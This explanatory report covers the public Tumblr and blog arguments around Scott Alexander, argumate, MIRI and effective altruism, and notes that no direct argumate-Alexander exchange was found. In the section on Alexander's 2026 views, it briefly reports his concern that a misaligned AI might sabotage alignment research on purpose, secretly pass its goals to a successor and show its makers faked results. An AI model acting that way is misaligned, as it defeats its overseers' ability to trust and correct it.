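# The exchanges between argumate and Scott Alexander on rationalist Tumblr

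## The two writers, the medium and the surviving record

Argumate is a pseudonymous blogger on Tumblr, a social network whose users copy one another's posts onto their own blogs and reply underneath. Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist and essayist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He posted on Tumblr as slatestarscratchpad. From about 2015, the two argued there in public about AI risk, effective altruism and the habits of the rationalist community, the people and blogs that grew up around the website LessWrong. AI risk is the danger that AI far more capable than people will pursue goals that harm or destroy humanity. Effective altruism is the movement to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.

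None of these exchanges could be opened. Searches for argumate's name found none, and argumate's own blog, where they may well survive, could not be reached. Without them, it is impossible to list dates or subjects or to tell who replied last. Even the starting year and the three topics are unsupported by any text that was opened.

### The community they argued about

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Rationality community* lists among the group's interests cognitive bias, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and Bayesian epistemology (holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in). The entry names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alexander as two heavy influences on the community, so when Alexander argued about its habits, he was discussing something he had helped to shape.

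Yudkowsky came first. Freethought Blogs' *Effective Altruism* (2020), an outsider's account, describes him as a self-taught blogger and charismatic leader who cared about critical thinking, AI and transhumanism (the hope of improving humans through technology). His "Sequences", a long series of essays, served as the community's foundational text. The account traces many of the community's eccentricities to him, but holds that if rationalism ever was a cult of personality, it no longer is. Alexander once joked that rationalism is the belief that Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph. More seriously, he described the community as a tribe, formed when people who already differed from their neighbours in some ways found a flag to rally round and then developed a culture.

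The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was an early promoter of concern about AI risk and made much of its early case in blog posts. A book on MIRI's website, by the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, collects a long series of posts in which they debated whether AI might take off very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". It also includes guest posts by two other writers, a transcript of a debate the pair held in person in 2011, and a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to work out the dynamics of such a takeoff. People who quarrelled over MIRI on blogs were therefore using the same medium MIRI had used for much of its argument. MIRI's outlook has not softened since. In 2025 it offered study questions, facilitation and free copies to groups reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, according to yams in *yams's Shortform*,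 a running page of short posts on LessWrong.

Effective altruism overlaps with all this but is separate. Its adherents rank problems by scale, give foreigners the same weight as compatriots, and often give animals the same weight too. Many of them now want to slow AI development. Others accept the same principles but disagree about AI, so someone can criticize MIRI without criticizing effective altruism, or the reverse.

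### From LessWrong to Tumblr

Until about 2013, most of the rationalist community's discussion took place on LessWrong, where Alexander first wrote under the name Yvain. Yudkowsky then more or less stopped posting there because he no longer enjoyed it, and many others followed, moving to personal blogs and Tumblr. Rationalists called the result the LessWrong Diaspora.

Alexander launched Slate Star Codex in the same year, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Slate Star Codex*, and wrote there about science, medicine, philosophy, politics and futurism. Freethought Blogs calls it the closest thing the scattered community had to a central blog, though with much less influence than Yudkowsky once had. The rationalists who moved to Tumblr mixed with people who read them in order to disagree. In this report, "rationalist Tumblr" means the loose group of blogs, some by rationalists and some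 by their critics, that discussed the rationalist community's ideas.

Keeping track of all this was hard even at the time. One LessWrong user ran a digest of rationalist writing from other sites for a few weeks, but let it lapse before getting round to Tumblr. Another kept a "Rationalist Masterlist" of Tumblr users. A Reddit forum set up for the purpose seemed to have died out by mid-2016. The *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement*, last given a large update on 25 May 2017, files Slate Star Codex under psychiatry, analysis of ideology and miscellany. Directories like these help a reader find a blog, but they are little help in finding a particular argument between two people, which is difficult on Tumblr.

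### How a reblog chain works

A Tumblr conversation is spread across the participants' blogs in a reblog chain, where each reply makes a new copy of the earlier text. Suppose Ann publishes a post and Ben reblogs it with a reply. Ben's blog now has a copy of Ann's text with his reply underneath. If Ann responds by reblogging Ben's copy, her blog gets a second post with all three layers of text. Her first post stays as it was, without Ben's reply.

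If Cat then reblogs Ann's first post with a different objection, Cat's copy contains Ann's words and Cat's, but none of Ben's. The conversation is a tree in which every reblog is a node, and the page for each node shows only the path from there back to the first post. Someone who lands on Cat's version cannot tell from the text that Ann went on to answer Ben. To learn who had the last word, a reader would have to follow every branch to its end. A copy found by chance shows that the conversation got at least that far, but not that it stopped there.

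A reblog also stays up after the original post is deleted, so part of an argument can end up in the archive of somebody who took no part in it. The only argumate posts available here were found that way.

Both posts appear in *October 2024* (2024), one month of another user's Tumblr backup, which does not give their original dates. One is a chain that Argumate begins by calling the lack of any way to coordinate the global economy one of humanity's biggest challenges. Argumate then partly retracts this, suggesting that the problem may only follow from our inability to coordinate anything else at that level. A user called humanity-and-society asks whether other countries also have large numbers of religious people who rage at any hint of world government, or whether this is peculiar to America. Argumate replies that Americans worry about a world government run by the United Nations, the Pope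 or the Illuminati, while "people outside the US already have One World Government", run by the US.

In the backup, this short conversation has six name lines above three passages of text. The names run from the latest reblogger down to the first author, while the passages run from the first remark to the last. Three of the name lines belong to people who reblogged the chain without adding anything. The backup has also lost the indentation that would link each name to its words, so a reader has to match the last name to the first passage and work outward. A reader could easily credit argumate's closing joke to one of the silent rebloggers, or credit argumate with the question in the middle. In a longer, angrier exchange, a similar mistake could reverse who held which view.

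### What can be documented

The other argumate post is about voting. The backup contains three identical copies in a row, presumably because its owner reblogged the post three times. Argumate had voted several days before an election and pointed out that something dramatic might still happen before election day, when it would be too late to change the vote. Argumate could also have voted the same way a month earlier, and so asked why the polls open for one particular week and why people can vote only once.

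Argumate sees the secret ballot as the obstacle. Ballots carry no names, so officials cannot find and replace a voter's old ballot, and a second vote would add to the first. Argumate proposes storing each vote under an opaque hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the voter, and keeping the record that links hashes to people somewhere else. Argumate compares this to postal voting, where an outer envelope identifies the voter and an inner one hides the ballot. People could then revise their votes whenever they liked, which would leave little need for elections as such and even less for opinion polls. It would also allow experiments with finer-grained representation and with liquid democracy, in which voters can delegate their votes and take them back.

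The envelope comparison is a bit generous to the scheme. Once a clerk separates the two envelopes, the link between voter and ballot is gone, but a vote that can change next month needs a lasting link, and argumate doesn't say who would keep it. Still, the post shows argumate examining which features of an institution are arbitrary and raising the main objection before a critic does.

Neither of these two posts mentions AI, effective altruism or the rationalist community, and Alexander does not appear in either. Setting the voting scheme against his doubts about systemic change, or treating the remark on global coordination as a view about whether countries could agree to restrain AI, would read more into the posts than they contain. Other Tumblr critics' views can't be attributed to argumate either, since rationalist Tumblr had many sceptics who did not necessarily agree with one another.

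For Alexander the difficulty is different. Plenty of his writing is easy to find, but he reportedly asked people not to link to specific posts on his Tumblr. The *Diaspora roundup thread, 15th June 2016* (2016), a LessWrong experiment in which readers shared links to writing by the scattered community, gave his request as the example for its rule against linking to anyone who did not want it. The thread's author was not aware that he had withdrawn it. This is a second-hand report, and Alexander may have changed his mind since. But the request is easy to honour, and it may be one reason why so few outside pages link to his side of any Tumblr argument.

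The request, as reported in the thread, covers links to posts on Alexander's own Tumblr, but not his essays. Read literally, it also doesn't cover a reblog chain on argumate's blog, though such a chain would reproduce Alexander's replies in full. The considerate course is to cite the essays where they state the point, use a chain on argumate's blog where one is available, and leave Alexander's individual Tumblr posts unlinked.

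Alexander's essays are well preserved. He took Slate Star Codex down on 23 June 2020 because he feared that a *New York Times* article would publish his full name. Its contents were back online a month later, with comments switched off, and he opened Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. Useful pieces on the subjects of the Tumblr arguments include his side of a 2014 dispute about MIRI and the Slate Star Codex essays *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), on a common criticism of effective altruism, and *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), on disputes that keep coming back. He often opens an essay with a note on how far he stands by it. In the note on *Beware Systemic Change*, he says that after reading the comments he was no longer sure he agreed with the first part, so quoting that part as his settled opinion would misrepresent him.

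An essay is also a poor guide to what its author said to one particular opponent. People make concessions in replies that they leave out of essays, and they also lose their tempers in replies. Alexander's descriptions of how people on Tumblr dismiss AI risk are good evidence of what he thought he was arguing against, but much weaker evidence of what any one of those people believed. His essays are enough to describe his positions on AI risk and effective altruism in some detail, but argumate's positions can't be described until someone reads the posts.

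## AI risk and the value of MIRI's work

Argumate's views on AI risk and MIRI remain unknown. The fullest account of a Tumblr dispute about MIRI is *Tumblr on MIRI*, an essay Alexander published on Slate Star Codex in October 2014. The critic in that dispute was su3su2u1, who had a physics doctorate and worked in machine learning. Argumate does not appear in the essay.

Alexander was not a neutral reporter. He disclosed that he had done odd jobs for MIRI some years before, and he chose which of su3su2u1's replies to quote. But he quoted su3su2u1 at length and gave su3su2u1 the last word before his own summary. Tarn and Robby joined in on Alexander's side, and Robby worked at MIRI.

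MIRI worried about a very fast takeoff, which Alexander called an "intelligence explosion" and which Yudkowsky had debated with Hanson. Alexander said most AIs had primitive goal systems that nobody had tested on an intelligent entity, so a superintelligence might end up with goals that look arbitrary or insane to people. MIRI wanted to warn the world and to start research on goal systems that would stay predictable as AI grew smarter. Alexander was writing about MIRI as an organization and asked his readers not to debate whether any of this was likely.

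### Publicity or research

Su3su2u1 began with a jab, saying that almost every effective altruist they knew gave money to MIRI, which on its record was "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization", so the donors might as well have been paying for their own entertainment. Alexander replied that MIRI didn't produce fan fiction and that what its employees did in their spare time was their own business, though he thought it had once given Yudkowsky a couple of weeks off to write some as outreach. In 2016 he complained on Slate Star Codex that nobody on Tumblr could dismiss AI risk without also insulting the people who worry about it. The fan fiction remark fits that complaint, but most of the exchange that followed does not.

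Alexander answered the charge that MIRI did little of value with a list of examples. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had given MIRI's cause favourable attention, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* had drawn partly on MIRI's ideas. MIRI's research workshops had produced what looked like a way around a classic limit on defining truth within logic. Shane Legg, an AI researcher whose early work MIRI had helped fund, had been pivotal in persuading Google to set up an AI ethics board.

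Alexander admitted that crediting MIRI with all this took some faith, since Legg and the others might have pushed for the same board without hearing of MIRI. He reasoned that very few people held the idea in 2000, that MIRI existed to spread it, and that it had since spread very far, so MIRI was probably doing something right. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show how much of the spread was due to MIRI.

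Su3su2u1 considered most of the list advertising, and asked how many of the admirers on it had published anything in computer science or pure mathematics, let alone AI. Famous backers prove little, su3su2u1 argued, since BlackLight Power had raised nearly $100 million even though its founder thinks he can get energy by burning water. Su3su2u1 counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's whole existence, and said that most physics students publish that many papers on their own in about half the time. Few academics cited any of this work, apart from MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford citing each other. Su3su2u1 did find one series of papers interesting, on Löb's theorem, which deals with what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The result looked right but had not yet been peer reviewed.

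Alexander's side answered that outreach had been one of MIRI's main goals, and that su3su2u1 was treating success at it as self-promotion. They compared this to dismissing Al Gore's climate film as fundraising for Gore. They also argued that people within the field had noticed MIRI. Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, gave three pages of their widely used AI textbook to the idea that success in AI might end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky there. Russell was also due at MIRI's next workshop. Several MIRI researchers had doctorates in mathematics or computer science or were working towards them, which Alexander thought was a good number for an organization with a budget of about $1 million a year.

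The textbook is a good answer to the comparison with BlackLight, because Russell and Norvig could judge the ideas and Hawking and the investors could not. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about research. Su3su2u1 had attended workshops with Nobel-winning physicists but had never "worked with" them, and said that if Russell wanted to help, he could best do so by publishing a strong technical result with Yudkowsky. Alexander conceded that having well-known sympathizers did not show that MIRI could produce research at their level. Their support showed that MIRI's outreach had reached academic AI, and he took it as some evidence that MIRI was on the right track.

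### The turn to mathematics

Robby said the papers were missing because MIRI had only just begun to concentrate on mathematics. In April 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", AI that stays safe for people however capable it becomes. Until then, much of its research had been about strategic questions that no journal covered, such as when to expect advanced AI and how much to worry about it.

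Su3su2u1 didn't accept this. In talks before 2013, MIRI had described Friendly AI research as its primary purpose and claimed to be uniquely able to do it. Alexander quotes MIRI's 2008 website to show that outreach was one of three main goals, but the sentence he quotes puts research first, which supports su3su2u1. But eighteen months is little time to write, submit and publish mathematics, so donors could learn a good deal about MIRI's past from its paper count in October 2014, but very little about its new programme. Su3su2u1 partly conceded this, saying that Muehlhauser seemed to have noticed MIRI's problems and might yet fix them, but saw no sense in funding an ineffective organization because it looked as though it might change.

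Alexander and his allies had other explanations for the lack of citations, not all of them consistent with each other. Robby said that MIRI wanted to publish but was short of staff, that it would have loved to have a full-time science writer, and that Yudkowsky was very slow at formal writing. Some New York rationalists thought MIRI was right not to bother, because academics who chase citations spend their time formatting and resubmitting papers instead of discovering things. Alexander, who was struggling with the paperwork for a study of a psychiatric screening tool at the time, had some sympathy for this view.

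In mathematics, though, writing up a result is part of the work. A research mathematician who commented on Slate Star Codex as Jadagul reported that a surprising number of sketched proofs fail when someone tries to write them out in full. Alexander's side had a stronger argument about citations, which was that researchers cite work in their own field and MIRI's field barely existed. In a paper on the details of a learning algorithm, Russell had no reason to cite an estimate of when superintelligence would arrive.

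In the last reply, Su3su2u1 corrected the misreading that citations mattered for their prestige. Su3su2u1 asked, "Why should I measure the means when I can directly measure the ends?" If the goal of outreach was to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, citations showed which researchers were doing so, whereas an op-ed by a famous physicist was at best a step towards that goal.

This is su3su2u1's best argument, and nobody in the essay quite answers it. But citations are less direct evidence than su3su2u1 suggests, because they record only that somebody used one paper in writing another. A researcher who read Bostrom, grew worried and argued for an ethics board at work would leave no citation. Alexander claimed that MIRI had this kind of influence but couldn't prove it.

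By the end, Alexander saw some agreement that MIRI had done well at bringing AI risk to public attention and badly at getting published and cited. The two sides still disagreed about whether the publicity was an achievement in itself or a first step that MIRI had failed to follow up. They also disagreed about whether MIRI's thin publication record was to be expected of a small group in a new field or a failure at the task it should be judged on.

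The exchange did little to change Alexander's opinion of MIRI. He suggested that even on the harsher reading, its staff might be inexperienced amateurs who were "the only people willing to try something difficult but necessary", in which case they deserved more support and perhaps some prodding. That argument depends on MIRI being alone in the field. Yet in the next paragraph he passed on Robby's advice that donors with doubts about MIRI could give to the Future of Humanity Institute, which had plenty of papers and citations.

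### Three separate questions

Disputes like this one conflate whether advanced AI is dangerous, whether work on the danger was useful at the time, and whether MIRI did that work well. Alexander had excluded the first question, but it kept coming up. BlackLight's physics is wrong, so comparing MIRI to it suggests that the danger from AI is imaginary too, which a low citation count could not show. Support from Hawking, a physicist, is at most a weak reason to take the danger seriously, and it is hardly a reason to think well of MIRI's research.

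The people su3su2u1 cited in closing also addressed different questions. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was judging how well MIRI worked when he complained that its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and "rationality training" and little on the theory they were supposed to develop. When a commenter suggested that GiveWell could not risk endorsing such an odd charity, Alexander replied that GiveWell would have kept quiet if that were so. He believed it had nothing against MIRI in principle and sincerely thought MIRI fell short of a very high standard.

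Paul Christiano, who had produced some of MIRI's most promising mathematics, disagreed with MIRI mainly about the danger of AI. He thought it very unlikely that AI would leap to superhuman ability without warning. He also doubted that MIRI was much better prepared for the technical difficulties than future mainstream AI researchers would be.

That last doubt came closest to the question of whether the work was useful yet, but neither side pursued it. Someone could believe that AI might kill everyone and still think it was premature to work on the mathematics of that risk in 2014, when nobody knew how advanced AI would be built. In that case, funding MIRI would have been a poor use of money even if its researchers were brilliant. Or the work might have been urgent but MIRI bad at it, in which case a worried donor should have funded someone else to do it.

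### Alexander's odds in 2026

In June 2026, after someone had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, Alexander listed his current ones in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He does not name MIRI, but he is now much more specific about the danger. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds that it will be plainly smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields within another four years. This pace is fast, but slower than the explosion he described in 2014. He says one of the biggest gaps in his thinking is how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

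His main estimate is the probability that the first AIs past a "point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. After that point, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to do this. He puts the probability at 20% given what companies actually do, and would put it at 50% if they pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encourage.

The lower figure rests on the possibility that an AI will become good enough to solve the alignment problem (giving AI the goals people intend) before any AI can take over. People could then set millions of copies to work on it. Alexander thinks this could fail because alignment may be too philosophical for machines that learn best from tasks with clear answers, or because an AI with bad goals might do the research badly on purpose. But he points out that such an AI would want to pass its goals on to its successor,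 so it would have to do the research well in secret while showing its makers faked results. They would have a better chance of catching that.

His reasons have changed along with his estimates. In 2014 he worried about primitive goal systems that nobody had tested on intelligent entities. By 2026 he found language models "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting", and thought they already seemed to know a great deal about human values. He placed some hope in training that uses AI feedback to steer a model towards those values. He was still less optimistic than the average member of the public, and he suspected that his optimism about particular techniques came from not understanding them well enough to see their flaws.

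He also thinks safety work matters a great deal. He estimates that the chance of disaster would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team that its company treated as an afterthought. That estimate doesn't apply to the 2014 quarrel, because it is about teams inside companies with powerful AI to study, and MIRI had no such AI. The 2014 essay mentions none of the techniques he discusses in 2026, such as looking inside models for signs of deception.

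By then MIRI had changed course again. In its 2024 communications strategy, it put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research, and said it wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. This undid much of the earlier change that Alexander had asked su3su2u1 to make allowances for. It doesn't prove that the mathematics was bad, since a group can drop a sound programme because it expects to run out of time. One reader who welcomed the new strategy gave that reason, but wondered whether people hired for technical work could switch to politics.

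Alexander doesn't go as far as MIRI. He "nervously but committedly" supports campaigning for a pause, by which he mostly means a monitored slowdown, agreed between the United States and China, that gives researchers time to test each generation of AI. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because small groups outside both countries' control would eventually be able to race ahead.

### Are AI researchers paying attention?

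Su3su2u1's test was whether working AI researchers paid attention to MIRI's ideas. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories may not all be researchers, and worrying about AI doesn't necessarily mean paying attention to MIRI's ideas.

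The letter is most relevant to whether advanced AI is dangerous. Its signers are close to the technology and their employers profit from it, yet they want a way to slow it down. They could be wrong, but the old complaint about cosmologists doesn't apply to them. The letter is much weaker evidence about whether the work was useful in 2014, because the signers may have reached their view by watching the systems of the 2020s, without help from earlier writing.

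It is hardly evidence of whether MIRI did its work well. Alexander could point out that the idea has kept spreading since 2014, but crediting MIRI for this would take the same faith as before. Su3su2u1's preference for citations looks better here than it did in 2014, because a signature shows that somebody is worried but, unlike a citation, not whose work they used.

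## Effective altruism and the norms of argument

Su3su2u1 questioned the quality of MIRI's work. Left-wing critics of effective altruism doubted that the movement was doing the right kind of work, because it paid for medicine and bed nets but did not try to change the politics that keep people poor. Alexander wrote at length about effective altruism and about the rationalist community's habits of argument. It is not known whether argumate agreed with the left-wing critics, or what, if anything, argumate wrote about those habits.

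### Bed nets or politics

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made the left's case against effective altruism in a review of *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's book on the subject. She called the movement conservative because it took the world's institutions as given. She wrote that MacAskill did not address the deep sources of misery, such as debt, imperialism, war and the trading system, and she doubted that the movement's methods could. To estimate the value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, someone would have to quantify the value of a society unlike any that exists.

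Many of the movement's leaders answered that they fully supported systemic change. Alexander, who said he had no affiliation with the organized movement, believed them but did not take the same position. He explained why in *Beware Systemic Change*, on Slate Star Codex.

Alexander called healing the sick "man versus nature" because nearly everyone wants it done and the obstacle is a shortage of resources. He called raising the minimum wage "man versus man" because many people oppose it and have so far done at least as well as its supporters. Some political causes, he wrote, are closer to the first kind. People of all parties dislike corporate welfare, so ending it mostly takes attention and organization. Even the Koch brothers, who opposed laws to cut carbon emissions, would not object if a private donor fitted scrubbers to every smokestack at no cost to anyone else. But Alexander took Srinivasan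 to mean contested causes, up to and including ending global capitalism, a system many people like.

He then staged a dialogue between Alice, who wants effective altruists to take up politics, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob first objects that the money would be wasted. If some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, the parties stand where they did before and the sick are $20 million worse off. Alice replies that the money wouldn't split evenly, because effective altruists tend to think alike. She says half of Americans are creationists, but she expects fewer than 5% of effective altruists to be. Bob answers that they might then all agree on the wrong side. Plenty of clever people already study politics hard, he says, so doing better than them should be about as difficult as beating the stock market.

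The stock market comparison is the weakest step. An investor who spots an underpriced share makes money by buying it, and the buying corrects the price. Spotting a bad law brings no similar profit, while the people who profit from the law will often pay to keep it. Bad policies can therefore last long after well-informed people have recognized that they are bad. Alice says there is no efficient market in politics, but Alexander doesn't have her make this argument.

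Bob's historical argument is stronger. He says that nearly all educated, pro-science people in the 1920s admired the Soviet Union, and that smart people were wrong about eugenics too. His main example is Friedrich Engels, who took a job he disliked in his father's company so that he could support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. Effective altruists call this "earning to give", and Marx was an excellent choice of beneficiary if the aim was influence. Bob counts the result as mass murder with no lasting benefit. Alice suggests keeping to well-understood reforms. Bob replies that this would take humility, which he sees no sign of in a movement whose members share memes mocking anyone who opposes open borders, and says he will "stick to buying bed nets".

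Engels shows how badly support for a contested cause can turn out, but he is one case, and Bob picked him because the result was disastrous. The campaign against slavery also set man against man, and a donor who followed Bob's rule would have stayed out of it. Bob also concedes much of what Srinivasan alleged. He doesn't deny that bed nets leave the world's institutions alone, but he thinks that is safer.

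After reading the comments, Alexander was no longer sure that he agreed with this part of the essay, and he didn't know how to balance his support for some systemic causes against his worry about others. His later views on AI show why that is hard. In 2015 he put AI risk with the uncontested causes, because people who found it silly were happy to let others work on it. The pause he supports in 2026 is man versus man by his own distinction, because governments would have to impose it on people who want to carry on, and a donor couldn't buy it the way one could buy scrubbers.

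The rest of the essay is about recruitment, and Alexander still thought that argument was right, though he allowed that other benefits might outweigh the harm. He put full support for open borders at 7% of Americans, so a movement that campaigns for open borders and calls its opponents stupid insults most of the people it wants to recruit. He also recalled a recent Effective Altruism Summit that advertised vegetarian meals and added other options at the last second. Although he was two thousand miles away, people inundated him with arguments about it on Facebook, Tumblr and his blog, and several threatened to leave the movement. He feared that a dispute over capitalism would do more damage.

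Some effective altruists already wanted to distance the movement from AI risk for a similar reason, that it made them look weird. Alexander agreed that its supporters should keep fairly quiet about AI risk in public. By the time he defended the movement on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, it was too late for that. One reader described a common feeling that effective altruism had been fine when it was about saving more lives per dollar, but that "the whole turn towards AI doomerism sucks", and asked whether the two were separable. The ideas are separable, since someone can buy bed nets because the evidence for them is good and have no opinion about superintelligence. They are harder to separate within one movement, where each cause affects the other's reputation.

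Another reply defended the movement's research against the worry that working out how to do the most good could go on forever. By that logic, a student with an hour to study would spend it all in "philosophical loops" and conclude that studying was impossible. In practice, the research costs a very small share of donations, and doing it centrally saves donors from repeating one another's work. That is a good answer for charities whose results can be counted, but it doesn't help with Srinivasan's revolution, or with AI risk, where the calculations depend on guesses about conditions nobody has observed.

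### Horse or mule

By March 2016 Alexander was tired of the arguments that kept recurring on rationalist Tumblr. He had made a joke calendar of them to shame its users, himself included. Some users replied that they really should be ashamed, and he decided they were right. He discussed the problem in *Against Interminable Arguments* on Slate Star Codex.

His example comes from the musical *Fiddler on the Roof*. Tevye describes a village that never fights, except for one time over a horse that some people thought was a mule. Somebody interrupts to say that it was a mule that some people thought was a horse, and soon the whole village is shouting one word or the other. Alexander thought rationalists were prone to this because they expect one another to defend their beliefs with evidence and to seek out counterarguments, which are norms he admired. People in such a community see reviving an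 old argument as a virtue and staying out of it as cowardice.

He joined productive discussions because he wanted to, but joined interminable ones because he felt he had to. When a bad argument seemed to be convincing everybody else, he had an almost irresistible urge to correct it. He also found insults hard to ignore, especially when they targeted his friends and onlookers agreed with them. And he believed that some groups deliberately tried to make their opponents' views disreputable, so that anyone who didn't fight back would become a laughingstock or have to hide what they thought.

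People who argue under that kind of pressure have little reason to change their minds, because they came to defend a position and admitting a complication would defeat the purpose. They also have a reason to be hostile, since making the other side feel bad may discourage it from trying again. Their opponents, and bystanders who agree with those opponents, then feel forced to reply in kind. The fight dies down when everyone feels they have put up a decent defence, and starts again when somebody questions that.

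Alexander's example of the insults was the way Tumblr users dismissed AI risk. He wrote that "nobody on Tumblr" could express doubt without adding that only "cultish sci-fi dorks" worried about it, people too brainwashed to look up what real scientists thought. He said something similar about Tumblr's feminists, so he was complaining about the manners of the whole site. He named nobody, and "nobody on Tumblr" is too sweeping to describe argumate or anyone else.

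The dispute over MIRI's output doesn't quite fit his theory. It began with an insult, and both sides still conceded points.

### No duty to answer

Alexander wanted people to block trolls but be patient with newcomers, who haven't heard the old arguments and may mistake a refusal to repeat them for a refusal to discuss anything. He also wanted newcomers to put up with being sent to the archives.

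He also asked people to notice when a debate is harder on one side than the other. Someone who isn't trans might ask a trans person, out of curiosity, why chromosomal sex shouldn't settle a person's gender, but the trans person has had that conversation two thousand times and finds it insulting. Alexander felt a little like this when strangers told him that a superintelligent AI would realize that paper clips are silly and choose compassion instead, and he wanted to tell them to google it. (An AI that cares only about making paper clips is a stock example in arguments about AI risk.)

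Above all, he wanted communities to make clear that nobody has to defend a belief whenever someone asks, and that silence doesn't prove a person is taking the belief on faith. He was moving to email, where there is no audience to perform for, and to books and long blog posts. He would rather read the best book by someone he disagreed with, then talk over any remaining questions with one or two people he knew.

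The first commenter, Jiro, objected that this lets people refuse to answer anyone who hasn't read a hundred-page document. Another commenter replied that academia works this way, and works far better than almost everything else. A third pointed out that nobody needs thirty years of study to reject astrology. Yrro described the frustration of reading the long article, still disagreeing for the same reasons, and being unable to get anyone to link to an actual answer. One commenter took such reluctance as a sign that no answer existed, noting that when newcomers raised the usual points about high-frequency trading, informed people just sent them to an introduction the commenter had written.

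This is the best objection to Alexander's norm. To an outsider, someone tired of answering a criticism looks the same as someone who has no answer. Linking to an existing answer is an easy way to show the difference, because a community that has dealt with a point nine thousand times should have one reply good enough to send. In Alexander's paper-clip example, the usual reply is shorter than his explanation of why he would rather not reply. It is that an AI could understand why people prefer compassion to paper clips and still prefer paper clips.

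Links do not always help. One commenter recalled that trolls used to pose as newcomers asking for a simple explanation, so regulars had grown suspicious of people who asked. Links are also little use when people disagree about premises. A commenter called Zorgon compared this to theology, where centuries of careful argument do nothing for a person who rejects the underlying assumption. Srinivasan was in roughly that position, because she doubted that anyone could calculate the value of remaking society. A link to a more careful calculation would not have answered her.

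Email has a different drawback in that it doesn't reach bystanders. Alexander felt forced into arguments partly because bystanders were being won over. Email also lets him choose his critics. His doubts about the first half of his 2015 essay came from public comments, which anyone could write. A couple of friends might not have raised the same objections by email.

### What sarcasm is good for

Alexander had a bleak view of hostile argument. On Slate Star Codex he guessed that "easily 90%" of online discussion worked by making people feel that holding an opinion would hurt their social standing, and he counted some long, carefully written, heavily cited articles in that share. He thought the best outcome for someone posting this way was that people with the wrong opinion never entered the space. If he was right, sarcasm drives off the readers best able to answer it and leaves the writer with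 an audience that already agrees.

Argumate's joke that people outside the US already have a world government is a milder case. It answers the question about other countries, because people who think they already have a world government have less reason to dread a future one. It also makes an American reader look at American power from the outside, and it is harder to skip than a sober paragraph on the subject would have been. However, nobody can tell how literally to take it. The US can't pass laws for France, but anyone who objected on those grounds would seem to have missed the joke. Still, it insults nobody in the conversation, and it doesn't show how argumate wrote about rationalists.

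Alexander used sarcasm too. In Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, he imagined playing an "annoying person who's never read any economics" in an improv show, and wrote a speech in which the character complains that economists believe everyone is greedy or perfectly rational and that they failed to predict the housing bubble. The speech is funny because the complaints are so familiar, but familiar complaints can be right, and most economists did fail to predict the bubble. Parody like this can make readers embarrassed to raise a point whether or not anyone has answered it, which is close to what he disliked about Tumblr.

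### Leaving the argument

If argumate and Alexander argued about these subjects, how those arguments ended is unknown. Alexander's withdrawal from social media debate doesn't help to date a last exchange, because it was gradual rather than a decision made after one bad quarrel. He wrote in March 2016 that he was abandoning such debates "more and more". His reasons were general, mainly that terrible discussions often became manageable once they were out of the public eye.

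The drift may also have begun well before Alexander described it. Seventeen months earlier, he had brought the MIRI dispute from Tumblr to Slate Star Codex because he wanted to see what his readers there would say. He reportedly asked people not to link to his Tumblr posts, which would fit a wish for a smaller audience, but the report doesn't give a reason. What he wrote in 2016 is consistent with argumate being either someone he was tired of arguing with or someone he still enjoyed arguing with.
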